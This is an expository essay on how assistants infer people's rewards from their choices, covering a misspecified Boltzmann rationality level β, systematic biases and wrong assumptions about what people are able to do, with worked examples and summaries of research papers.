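A theorem in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) is evidence against all this. In the paper's model, a person orders a robot to take one action after another, and the robot estimates how much weight the person gives to each feature of an action. The robot uses maximum likelihood, meaning it picks the weights that make the orders it has received most probable. The paper proves that such a robot takes exactly the same actions whether its β is right or wrong.

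Only the product of β and the rewards affects the probabilities, so setting β to twice its true value halves the best-fitting reward weights without changing which action scores highest. Milli and colleagues suggest that this may be why maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method equivalent to maximum likelihood with β fixed at 1, works well in practice.

With unlimited data, a wrong β also leaves the ranking of policies intact in tasks with many steps. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) also shows that an observer who only needs to find the best policy can do so even if the person doesn't follow the Boltzmann formula, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. If a model assumes the person is perfect, however, any departure from its assumptions can lead it to the wrong policy, so replacing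 a high but finite β with the assumption of perfection is a more serious step than it looks.

The theorem also limits what we can conclude from the coffee-cup example. If two reward functions start out equally likely, the odds between them after several choices are exp(β × d), where d is the number of steady choices minus the number of jerky ones. Whatever β the assistant assumes, it favours the route that the person has taken more often. A high β makes the assistant overconfident, but this affects its behaviour only if its decision depends on more than which route the person has taken more often.

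### What makes β matter again

If the size of the rewards is fixed, the estimates cannot shrink to make up for an exaggerated β. Ghosal and colleagues impose such a limit by treating the four colour rewards as a vector of length 1. Suppose an assistant estimates how much a person values smoothness and speed in a route, and the squares of the two weights must add up to 1. The person cares only about smoothness and has a β of 0.5, so they choose the smoother of two equally fast routes 62 per cent of the time when it is smoother by one unit. If the assistant assumes a β of 5, it can explain this only with a smoothness weight of 0.1. The weight on speed must then be 0.995 or −0.995, so the assistant concludes that the person cares mainly about going fast or going slowly. It will not discover the error until it sees choices between routes of different speeds.

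Underestimating β can mislead the assistant in the same way. If the person cares mainly about speed, with a smoothness weight of 0.1 and a β of 5, their choices between equally fast routes look the same as those of someone who cares only about smoothness and has a β of 0.5. An assistant that assumes a β of 0.5 would then conclude that the person cares only about smoothness.

Milli and colleagues point out that β also matters when a robot has a prior belief and averages over everything it believes. Such a robot gives the person's orders more weight than its prior if it assumes that the person is nearly perfect, and less if it assumes that the person is almost random.

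Suppose the assistant starts out 90 per cent sure that the person wants the steady route, which is odds of nine to one, and then sees the person choose once. If the person chooses the jerky route, the odds that they want it rise by a factor of exp(β), which is 1.6 at β = 0.5 and 148 at β = 5. So an assistant that assumes β = 0.5 keeps to the steady route whatever the person chooses, while one that assumes β = 5 follows the person's choice. The table shows how often each assistant ends up with the route the person wants.

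| | Person's true β is 0.5 | Person's true β is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes 5 and follows the choice | 62% | 99.3% |
| Assumes 0.5 and keeps a prior that is right 90% of the time | 90% | 90% |
| Assumes 0.5 and keeps a prior that is right 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |

If the prior is as good as the assistant believes, overestimating the person lowers the assistant's success rate by 28 percentage points, and underestimating them lowers it by 9. This is the asymmetry that Ghosal and colleagues describe. But if the prior is right only half the time, the assistant does better to assume a β of 5, even for the person whose true β is 0.5. Assuming a low β makes the assistant rely more on the prior, so the safety of that assumption depends on how accurate the prior is.

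The third complication is a default action, such as asking another question, that the assistant abandons only when it is sure enough. Its confidence then affects what it does, even if it favours the right option. Suppose the two routes are equally likely at first, and the assistant must be 95 per cent sure before it stops asking. If it assumes a β of 5, a single choice by the person is enough. If the person's true β is 0.5, that choice will be wrong 38 per cent of the time.

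### What underestimating costs

Under the same rule, an assistant that cautiously assumes a β of 0.5 needs six more choices for one route than for the other before it is 95 per cent confident. If the person's true β is 5, the first answer was already 99.3 per cent reliable, and the other five questions wasted the person's time. People may stop answering carefully if an assistant keeps asking about what they have already made clear.

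An assistant that assumes more noise also takes longer to correct a mistaken prior. The assistant that began 90 per cent sure of the steady route needs five choices of the jerky route in a row to change its mind at an assumed β of 0.5, but only one at an assumed β of 5. Until it changes its mind, the assistant with the lower β keeps bringing the cup by a route the person has repeatedly rejected. These problems are temporary if the person keeps choosing and the assistant counts every choice, but they become permanent if the task ends first or the person gives up on an assistant that does not seem to listen.

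In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested how the amount of data affects which β is best to assume. They picked four values of β, ranging from random behaviour to near-perfect skill, generated demonstrations with each, and trained their method on every combination of true and assumed value. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and measured how much probability the learned policy gave to the best action. With few demonstrations, the method did best when the assumed β was below the true one. With more, the choice of β made a larger difference. Overall, a slight underestimate did better than an overestimate. This supports the advice to err on the low side, but does not justify assuming that the person is nearly random.

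An earlier test by Jeon and colleagues found that overestimating the person was harmful mainly when the person chose at random. Their simulated person could correct a robot's path near lava or switch the robot off, and the robot could learn from which one the person chose. When that choice was random, a robot that treated it as informative formed badly wrong beliefs and had high regret. When the person's true β for this choice was 2.5 or more, assuming an incorrect value did much less harm. Assuming the true value did not always give the lowest regret. Jeon and colleagues recommend ignoring this evidence if the person seems to choose poorly between types of feedback, and using it otherwise.

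### A bound on the loss

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put a limit on the loss from a mismatched β. Their learner chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, and tries to infer a reward function that will still work in others. Its error has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds of demonstrations. The other comes from the mismatch, and its size is at most a constant times

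(true β / assumed β − 1)²

This second part remains however many demonstrations there are. The squared term is 0.04 if the assumed β is 25 per cent too high and about 0.06 if it is 20 per cent too low. For errors by the same factor, the limit is therefore looser for underestimates, the reverse of what Ghosal and colleagues found. The term would be 0.25 at twice the true value and 1 at half the true value, but the result assumes a small mismatch and may not apply to errors that large.

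A limit that never reaches zero is compatible with the theorem of Milli and colleagues because the two results measure different things. Villin and colleagues also show that a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards. However, their measure of success includes a bonus for varied behaviour, so the scale of the rewards affects how the learner should act. Its behaviour becomes too predictable if the rewards are too large and too random if they are too small. An assistant that simply takes the best action would avoid this loss. The limit is also only an upper bound on how bad the mismatch could be, so the looser figure for underestimates does not prove that they do more damage.

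The result assumes that the rescaled rewards stay within the largest size the learner allows. Only underestimating β can push them past this limit, because it inflates the rewards, while overestimating β shrinks them.

### Measuring β

Overestimating and underestimating a person's reliability cause different problems, so it would help to measure that reliability, represented by β. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes β as unidentifiable from choices alone without a calibration reward, meaning a task in which the designer already knows what each outcome is worth.

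Suppose the designer tells a person that the steady route earns 1 point and the jerky route earns none, and the person takes the steady route in 73 of 100 trials. The best-fitting β is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β for simulated people using four known reward functions and five pieces of feedback on each, and their estimates were off by about 0.05 on average.

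Very short calibrations can overestimate the person. If someone makes five choices and gets them all right, the best-fitting β is infinite, yet a person with a β of 1 would do this about one time in five. A designer could guard against this by starting with a moderate prior for β. People also may not pursue an assigned goal as reliably as their own, and Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to give people a calibration goal in some settings.

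A single rationality level may not be enough even for one person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that people demonstrating a task attend to some features and neglect others. Its robot asks for extra demonstrations that focus on the neglected features, and assigns them a different rationality level from the original ones. The designers chose both levels by testing them on simulated feedback, so they did not have to calibrate them for each user.

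Another option limits how far any one choice can mislead the assistant. The survey describes a model in which the person errs with a fixed probability on every question, however large the difference between the options. Suppose one answer in ten is a coin toss and the rest follow a β of 5. After the slip with the coffee cup, the assistant's belief in the true reward function would fall to about 6 per cent instead of 0.7 per cent. Even if the gap between the routes were much larger, the belief would not fall below 5 per cent, but under the plain Boltzmann formula it would fall almost to zero.

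In training language models, the relative values of β can matter even when the overall level does not. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* describes models trained on comparisons in which three out of four favoured an answer that reflected a cognitive bias. With β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, the trained models gave the unbiased answer about 1.7 per cent of the time on the larger of two tests. The figure rose to 67.6 per cent when another language model judged how biased each preferred answer looked and the training used a lower β for comparisons whose preferred answers looked more biased. The gain depended on how well the judge recognised each kind of bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for kinds it recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, but by 1 point at most for those where it did little better than chance.

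## Biases that a single rationality level cannot describe

A rationality level describes how often a person errs and how serious the errors are, but not their direction. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a student wants to finish a paper two weeks early, so she starts four weeks before the deadline, expecting the work to take two weeks. Suppose it takes five, and she finishes one week late. An assistant with a Boltzmann-rational human model assumes that she knew how long the work would take. Suppose the assistant initially considers it equally likely that she wants to finish two weeks early or one week late, and that she loses 1 point for each week between her finishing date and the one she wants. Her finishing date matches the second wish exactly and misses the first by three weeks. If she could have chosen from a wide range of starting dates, the odds favour the wrong wish by exp(3β)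 to one, where β is the rationality level.

After one paper, an assistant that assumes β = 0.5 favors the wrong conclusion about her wish by 4.5 to one, and one that assumes β = 5 favors it by more than three million to one. A lower β weakens the mistake but does not reverse it, and more evidence makes it worse. After five such papers, the assistant that assumes 0.5 favors the wrong conclusion by about 1,800 to one. Random errors would tend to cancel out over several papers, but hers all point the same way. An assistant that knew she underestimates by three weeks could infer her wish from a single paper.

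Suppose a short-sighted person values a nearby café at 1 point and a distant one at 3, but never thinks further ahead than the nearest café. They go to the nearby one, and would do the same if the values were reversed. The assistant can't learn from this choice which café they prefer, so it should ignore the choice, which amounts to setting β to 0. Setting β to 0 for the student would throw away good evidence. Her assistant needs a different human model, which it can't get by raising or lowering β.

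Skalse and Abate's condition for finding the best policy is that the person takes the best action most often. This condition separates noise from this kind of bias. Noise of any strength can satisfy it, but the student and the café-goer both violate it, because the action they take most often is the wrong one.

### Building biases from the Bellman equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared many biases by writing each as a change to the same equation. The Bellman equation defines the value V of a situation s for someone who plans perfectly:

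V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

For each situation s′ that might follow an action, the planner adds the reward for getting there to the value of being there, which is reduced by the discount rate γ, and multiplies the result by the probability of s′. It sums these products for each action and takes the action with the highest total. A computer solves the equation by starting with a guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle.

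Each part of the equation can go wrong in its own way:

| Changed part | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| The maximum | Noisy choice, as in the Boltzmann formula |
| The probabilities P | Optimism, pessimism, or a false sense of control over chance |
| The reward r | Loss aversion and insensitivity to large amounts |
| The sum of present and future reward | Caring only about the most intense moment |
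| The discounting of V | Short-sightedness, or impatience that is strongest for the near future |

Chan and colleagues simulated people with these biases in 20 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the situations had unknown rewards with four possible values each, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. An observer watched up to 30 steps and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Its score was the log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. An observer that thinks all 64 candidates equally likely scores 4.16. One that gives the true function a 50 per cent chance scores 0.69, and one that gives it a chance of one in a thousand scores 6.9.

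### Why a biased person can reveal more

When the observer knew the exact bias, every bias except distorted rewards had at least one strength at which 30 steps of behaviour were more informative than a perfect planner's, as measured by lower log loss. Strong optimism was the most informative, followed by treating the possible outcomes of an action as almost equally likely, and then by noise with β = 10. These comparisons used the most informative strength of each bias. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference harder.

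A perfect planner often does the same thing whatever the details of the reward function. In a simulated driving test, a car had to merge between two others, and the observer tried to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping to a target speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged almost the same way under all four, so the observer's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 of a blind guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged normally when speed mattered little, but left the road to overtake when it mattered a lot. This difference in behavior reduced the log loss to 0.690.

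Chan and colleagues also prove that a noisy chooser's choices can be arbitrarily more informative than a perfect chooser's. Suppose one option is worth 1, 2 or 3 points and the other is worth nothing. A perfect chooser always takes the first option, so the choice doesn't show which of the three values is right. Someone with β = 1 takes it 73, 88 or 95 per cent of the time, so an assistant can work out the value from the frequency. But it needs many repeated choices to measure that frequency, and it must also know β, because a person with β = 2 would choose an option worth 1 point 88 per cent of the time too. So only an assistant with an almost exactly right model of the human can use the extra information. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly so that robots can learn more from them, but they did not test this on real people.

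### Worse than learning nothing

In the same simulations, when the observer treated every biased person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its inferences were so poor that it could have done better by keeping its prior. In one small grid world, a short-sighted person walked to a modest reward nearby because they did not look far enough ahead to see a larger, more distant one. The observer concluded that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the distant one, or more.

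Chan and colleagues held β at 10 instead of fitting it, so some of the harm they found may come from overestimating the person. This could explain why their result seems to conflict with the finding of Ghosal and colleagues that fitting β helps with some biased people.

An observer with β = 0 ignores the behaviour and has exactly the same log loss as the prior. Whenever a β of 10 scores worse than the prior, a low enough β would therefore remove the excess loss, so that part of the harm comes from overconfidence. The remaining gap, between the best β and the correct model of the bias, comes from not knowing the bias. Chan and colleagues did not measure which β scores best, so their results do not show how large each part is. Log loss also penalises false confidence even when it does not affect what the robot does, whereas Ghosal and colleagues measured regret.

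Fitting β does not always find a safe value either. Suppose a designer calibrates the assistant by telling the student when to finish a paper, and she is three weeks late every time. The β that best predicts her behaviour is about 1/3. At that value, one late paper still reduces the probability the assistant gives her true wish from 50 to 27 per cent, and five reduce it to less than 1 per cent. Ghosal and colleagues likewise found that fitting β did not help with people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next. The calibration data could be used to correct for the student's bias, since they show that she is always late by the same amount, but β reflects only the size of her errors, not their direction.

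An approximate correction can still help. If the student underestimates by three weeks and the designer assumes two, the assistant's estimate will be off by one week, rather than three with no correction. Chan and colleagues found that an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Inference also improved when the observer assumed that short-sighted people had a different kind of short-sightedness than they actually did.

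### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases instead of choosing a bias in advance. They simulated people collecting rewards in a grid world and trained a neural network to imitate how those people planned. The robot then inferred the rewards by finding the ones that would make the network behave like the person. For comparison, the robot also used networks trained to imitate either a perfect planner or a Boltzmann-rational one. The scores below are percentages of the highest possible reward the robot could earn.

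| Simulated person | Robot assumes perfection | Robot assumes noise |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87.3 | 73.9 |
| Gives in to nearby temptations | 86.4 | 74.4 |
| Takes detours to avoid temptation | 87.5 | 77.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 |
| Average of all types, with and without noise | 67.0 | 79.7 |

The first four people were steady, meaning they always took the action their plan favoured. With them, the robot did better by overestimating the person than by assuming noise that was not there. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because a steady person usually ends up at the best location eventually, and a robot that assumes the person's destination is the best one can go straight there. The advantage disappeared when the people were also noisy, which is why assuming perfection has the lower average. So for a biased person, the safer error depends partly on whether the bias changes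 where they end up or only how they get there.

The learned models did better than both assumptions. The robot averaged 89.5 per cent when it first saw 7,000 examples that included the person's rewards. Without any known rewards, it averaged 86.4 per cent if its network began as a near-perfect planner and then adjusted to the data. Without that initial assumption of competence, the average fell to 2.6 per cent. We would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because a robot that assumes nothing about a person's competence cannot tell what they want from what they avoid.

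Neural networks also plan less accurately than exact methods. For a perfect planner, an exact model earned 98.1 per cent of the possible reward, while the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, and recommended a middle course between assuming biases and learning them.

### How much a small mistake can matter

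No human model will be exactly right, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even an almost correct one may not be good enough. For example, a person might be able to set a dimmer switch anywhere between dark and bright. In this example, people who like the dark are a billion times more likely than the assistant's model predicts to choose a setting in one stretch at the bright end that covers a trillionth of the switch's range. They would still land there less than once in a thousand tries, so the model describes their behaviour almost perfectly. But if the assistant's only observation is a setting in that stretch, it will conclude that the person likes bright light.

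The general theorem covers any task with continuous actions and any set of observations. However small the permitted mismatch, some human behaviour within it produces an error in the inferred reward at least half the largest possible. The proof places the quirks exactly on the observed actions, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice because the person would rarely produce such data.

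They recover a reassuring result from two assumptions. There must be a unique reward function that fits the data best, and the fit must worsen steadily as the assistant moves away from the best-fitting reward. A constant c measures how sharply it worsens. The mismatch D is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of the person's action and the probability the model gives it. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most

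(2/c) · D

With plentiful data, the inferred reward function is the one where the model's fit peaks. At the true reward function, the model predicts the person worse than a perfect model would by D, so moving to the inferred reward function can improve the prediction by at most D. Since the fit falls by at least c/2 times the squared distance from its peak, the squared distance between the true and inferred reward functions is at most 2D/c. Halving the guaranteed error therefore requires cutting D, the mismatch, to a quarter of its size.

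The second assumption fails when, as a reward rises, an action stops being the best choice and later becomes the best again. Hong and colleagues give the example of a small grid world in which moving up is best when a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The bound can also be too loose to help. They show that the mismatch grows at most linearly with an error in the discount rate, but with five actions, rewards of up to 1 point and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, their formula gives an upper limit of 167, while a model that picked among the five actions at random could never have a mismatch above 1.6.

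Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than these figures. In grid worlds, they simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated the chance of slipping, and the reward error grew gradually with the mismatch. They also asked ten people to land a spacecraft in a video game. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An assistant that assumed near-perfect piloting misjudged where they were trying to land. As the researchers made the human model more like the players, the error shrank, with no sudden failures. But each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad, which left little room for the ambiguity that their first assumption rules out.

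### Which mistakes inference tolerates

Skalse and Abate do not assume that a unique reward function fits best, and their conclusions are much less favourable. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model can have the wrong β and still infer the right ranking of policies, but any other error in the human model can change that ranking, however much data the observer has. For example, the ranking can change if the person's β varies from one situation to another. In a related model, where the person deliberately trades some reward for variety, only the weight on variety can safely be wrong. If the model assumes that the person is perfect, any error can change the ranking.

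Even a tiny error in the discount rate can matter. Suppose a reward function gives 990 points for entering a room, subtracts 10 for each further step inside and subtracts 1,000 for leaving. With a discount rate of 0.99, a visit that ends at the next step is worth 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0, and longer visits are also worth 0. An assistant that assumes this rate expects these points not to affect behaviour, so it cannot tell whether the person's reward function includes them. But if the person's discount rate is 0.98, the short visit is worth 10 points, and multiplying all the point values by 100 makes it worth 1,000.

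Skalse and Abate later measured how bad such errors can get, on a scale where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 is the maximum distance. Any error in the discount rate, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5. They also found that no continuous human model can guarantee a good inference after an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour. At β = 1, someone who chooses tea over coffee 50.1 per cent of the time prefers tea by 0.004 points, and someone who chooses it 49.9 per cent of the time prefers coffee by the same amount, so a tiny change in behaviour reverses the inferred preference. The person would lose almost nothing from this mistake, but the distance measure does not account for the overall size of the rewards.

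These theorems do not contradict the bound of Hong and colleagues, which does not apply when no single reward function fits best. That is the case here, because the room's payments could be added to any reward function without changing what the assistant predicts. Skalse and Abate argue that this is the normal situation. A designer could exclude huge payments that cancel out, and some restrictions do remove the problem, but the true reward function must satisfy them too. A wrong reward function that helps imitation can be good enough for a system that only imitates a person, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but not for an assistant that must pursue the person's goals in new circumstances.

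### One person, several rationality levels

In an example from *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a person teaches a robot to carry coffee past a laptop. They concentrate on keeping the cup upright, so its distance from the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot may conclude that the laptop does not matter to them. The paper therefore gives each feature i its own rationality level β_i, and makes the probability of a path proportional to

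exp(Σ β_i θ_i φ_i)

where θ_i is how much the person cares about the feature and φ_i is how much of it the path contains. Suppose the person cares equally about the cup and the laptop but has a β of 5 for the cup and 0.1 for the laptop. A robot that assumes a β of 1 for both will infer that the cup matters 50 times as much. It has underestimated the person's care with the cup and overestimated their care with the laptop, and no single β would correct the ratio.

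Only the product β_i θ_i affects the demonstrations, so inattention to a feature looks the same as indifference to it. To tell them apart, the robot looks for a feature that varies widely and names it when asking for more demonstrations. A study with 12 people and a real robot arm compared this with asking for more demonstrations without guidance, and with first showing people what the robot had learned. Naming the feature improved the robot's average score by 0.021 on a normalised scale, while the other two methods lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016. The differences were small but statistically clear. The robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test what happens when the robot misjudges where the person's attention lapsed.

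### People who are still learning

A person's errors can also change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes a viewer who tries several kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers. The early choices reflect what the viewer wrongly expected to enjoy, so an assistant that gives those choices full weight overestimates the viewer's self-knowledge.

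The paper first assumes only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero. An assistant can then do well by trusting the person and always guessing that their latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total shortfall exceeds the person's by at most 1 point. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much the person values the alternatives. For example, someone who always picks thrillers may dislike everything else or enjoy all films equally.

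The assistant can learn more from a person who stays noisy while their beliefs about the rewards become accurate. It counts how often they choose each option and inverts the Boltzmann formula to infer the rewards. Once they have tried every option, the assistant's average error shrinks towards zero as later choices outnumber the early mistakes, provided that no option becomes vanishingly rare. The assistant also needs the right β, since a wrong one would rescale the inferred rewards.

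## What the person is able to do

A person can know exactly what they want, choose without error and still get a poor result because they aren't able to do better. Ability determines which options a person has, and rationality is how well they choose among them. The Boltzmann formula represents ability with the choice set and rationality with β. An assistant that gets the choice set wrong may mistake a lack of skill for carelessness or a wish to fail.

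### The spilled coffee

In Jonnavittula and Losey's coffee example, the user spills three quarters of the coffee even when holding the cup as level as they can. Suppose the user's only other option was to overturn the cup. The robot starts out undecided between two reward functions. One gives a point for each quarter of the coffee that stays in the cup, and the other gives a point for each quarter that spills.

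If the robot knows the user's two options, it correctly infers that the user wants a level cup. Spilling three quarters was the better option for someone who wants a level cup (1 point versus 0) and the worse one for someone who wants a spill (3 points versus 4). At β = 1, the odds favour the level cup by 2.7 to one.

Now suppose the robot thinks the user could have spilled any number of quarters, from none to all four. The five possible results get the same five scores under both reward functions, in reverse order, so the sum in the Boltzmann formula is the same for both and only the score of the observed result matters. That score is 3 for someone who wants a spill and 1 for someone who wants a level cup. The odds favour spilling by exp(2β) to one, which is 7.4 to one at β = 1 and about 22,000 to one after five such demonstrations. A lower β slows the mistake but doesn't prevent it, as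 with the student who finished her papers late.

If the robot instead assumes that the user could have done nothing else, the demonstration has a probability of 1 under both reward functions, so the robot learns nothing about which one is correct.

### Why leaving options out is safer in the worst case

Jonnavittula and Losey prove a general version of this for a user who always picks the best available option (infinite β). They also assume the robot's version of the choice set includes whatever the user did. The table adds a third candidate, a user who wants to pour out exactly three quarters of the coffee, and all three have the same prior probability.

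| Options the robot assumes | Wants a level cup | Wants to pour three quarters | Wants an empty cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any spill from none to all | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Three quarters or all (correct) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Three quarters only | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The proof relies on the fact that the best option in a large set is still the best in any smaller set that contains it. If the robot leaves out some of the user's real options, the user's choice is therefore still the best of those that remain, judged by the user's true reward function. The choice has a probability of 1 under that function, so the robot never rules the function out. At worst, the robot leaves out every alternative and learns nothing from the choice.

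Adding options the user does not have removes this protection. One of them may be better than what the user did, like the level cup in the example. Because the robot assumes the user chooses perfectly, it infers that a user who wanted a level cup would have produced one, and it gives the true reward function a probability of zero. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero, so later demonstrations cannot correct the mistake.

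Jonnavittula and Losey also claim that a robot that overestimates the choice set is always at least as confident as one that knows it, and that a robot that underestimates it is never more confident. They measure confidence by entropy, which is higher when a belief is more spread out. The claim holds if every reward function starts out equally likely, because assuming a larger set can only rule out more of them, but it can fail otherwise. For example, a robot that starts with probabilities of 90, 5 and 5 per cent and wrongly rules out the first candidate ends up split evenly between the other two, so it is less confident than when it started. The guarantee that the true reward function is not ruled out holds for any prior that gives that function some chance.

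The robot can't learn the choice set just by waiting for the user to demonstrate all of it, because people who are trying to do well rarely choose their worst options. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that a user with a β of 5, who can either tilt the cup or overturn it, has at most a 29 per cent chance of overturning it at least once in 50 demonstrations.

### When the chooser is not perfect

Part of the guarantee still holds if the robot assumes a finite β and the user does the best they can. Suppose the robot's set contains n options, all of which the user really has. The true reward function makes the best option at least as likely as any other, so it gives the user's choice a probability of at least 1/n. No other reward function can give that choice a probability above 1, so a single demonstration can multiply the odds against the true reward function by at most n.

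Overestimating has no such limit, because an option the user lacks may be better than their choice by any margin. A level cup would have been worth 3 points more than the user's spill. If the robot wrongly counts a level cup among the user's options and assumes a β of 5, the spill has a probability of less than one in three million under the true reward function.

If the user also slips, the limit for underestimating no longer holds. When the user overturns the cup by accident, a robot that correctly assumes the user has two options will take this as evidence that they wanted an empty cup. But a reasonably careful user rarely slips, and their other demonstrations will outweigh the accidents. A robot that assumes the user has all five options will take both the accidents and the user's best efforts as evidence that they wanted to spill.

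### Comparing people with clumsier versions of themselves

A robot that assumes no alternatives is safe but useless, so Jonnavittula and Losey generate some that the user could probably have produced. Each is a variation on the user's own demonstration:

- A noisy version adds small random deviations, as if the joystick had slipped.
- A sparse version stays close to the original path but uses fewer commands.
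- A consistent version also stays close, but changes the commands as little as possible.

In the coffee task, these alternatives spill more than the user did, so the user appears to be trying to keep the cup level. The robot can then learn to spill less than the user.

The method treats the demonstration as close to the limit of the user's ability. That could mislead the robot when a skilled user meant exactly what they showed, such as pouring out a little coffee. The method could also fail if a variation happened to be better than the demonstration, for instance because steadier commands spilled less, and the robot would then end up overestimating the user.

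Jonnavittula and Losey first tested the method on simulated users with several values of β. One user could see lava only when close to it, two were limited in how often they could change their commands while balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, and one had to steer three cars but could control only one at a time. Robots that assumed the user could have done anything were overconfident. Robots that used the generated alternatives were more cautious than an ideal robot that knew the choice set, and they inferred from the flawed demonstrations what the user wanted.

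Ten students then gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks, using a two-axis joystick to control a robot arm with seven joints. In one task, they reached for a bin behind an obstacle without being able to rotate the gripper. In another, they stacked a marker while the researchers added noise to the arm's movements. The third was the coffee task, in which moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup. The method estimated the students' reward functions more accurately than a robot that assumed they could do anything, and produced behaviour with lower regret. It also did better than a version that used only the noisy alternatives. The students rated it higher than both (p < 0.01). But the researchers designed every task so that the students could not show what they wanted, so the study did not test the method on users who could.

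### The case for a large choice set

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, suggest the opposite, that designers err towards a large choice set. They classify errors by whether the robot leaves out real options, adds imaginary ones or does both, and by whether the person has access to the best option in the robot's and the person's sets combined. This gives five kinds of error rather than six, because the person always has the best option when the robot only leaves options out.

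Each kind of error was tested 24 times in simulated grids where a robot had to reach a goal and might cross lava. The simulated person gave the best demonstration they could. Regret was the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, so negative regret means the error helped.

| Robot's error | Person has the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves options out | Yes | 0.04 |
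| Adds options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The first two figures are mirror images because, if the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the real set with the assumed one turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely. Given the spread of the results, the average regrets of 0.04 and −0.04 are also far too small to show that either error is better.

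The worst failure, shown in the last row, can occur when the person's demonstration is the worst option in the robot's set, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants. In the coffee example, suppose the robot's set includes spilling nothing, one quarter, two quarters or three quarters, but omits overturning the cup. At β = 1, the odds in favour of spilling rise from 7.4:1 to 20:1. Adding the overturned cup makes the robot's mistake smaller, which is why a large set is advised. However, the average in the last row depends heavily on a few runs. The worst run had a regret of 24.7 and accounts for about half the total, while the median regret was zero for every kind of error.

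The results are consistent with Jonnavittula and Losey's ranking of the two pure errors. A robot that only left options out had an average regret of 0.04. A robot that added options had an average regret of 0.228 when the person lacked the best option, as the coffee user does. The advice conflicts because Freedman and colleagues worry about a robot that both leaves out real options and adds imaginary ones. Which options the robot includes matters more than how many. Both papers support including poor results that the person could have produced. Including everything is dangerous because it also brings in good results that the person could not have produced.

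The papers also disagree about confidence. Freedman and colleagues report that robots that left options out were overconfident on average, and that robots that added options were underconfident. This can happen with a finite β. Suppose β is 1, and a robot thinks a person is equally likely to prefer steady or jerky routes, with the preferred kind worth 1 point more to them. If the person takes the only steady route and rejects a jerky one, the robot becomes 73 per cent sure that they prefer steady routes. If there was a second, equally steady route, the robot should be only 67 per cent sure, because someone who likes steady routes might as easily have taken the other one. A robot that overlooks the second route is therefore slightly overconfident. But a robot that overlooks every alternative learns nothing from the choice and keeps its prior, so the pattern cannot hold for the most extreme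 underestimates.

Another advantage of a small choice set is that the robot can detect its error as soon as the person does something outside the set. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should then fall back on a safe plan. A robot that assumes the person has too many options never gets this signal.

### Waiting for help that never comes

When an assistant works alongside a person, its view of their ability also affects how it divides the work. It may leave them jobs they cannot do or will not get to if it expects too much, and do jobs they could have done themselves if it expects too little.

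*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why overestimating a partner is more dangerous than overestimating an opponent. In a competitive game, planning for a perfect opponent is the maximin strategy, and the opponent's mistakes can only help. In one example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent errs. In a cooperative game, the agent tries for 8 points, which requires its partner to make the right move, and gets only 1 when the partner errs.

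One study tested AI agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. Some agents had trained only with copies of themselves or with other AI agents, while others had trained with a model that imitated recorded human players. The first group did extremely well with partners like themselves but much worse with a simulated human. In a trial with 60 people, the agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall. They did better in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

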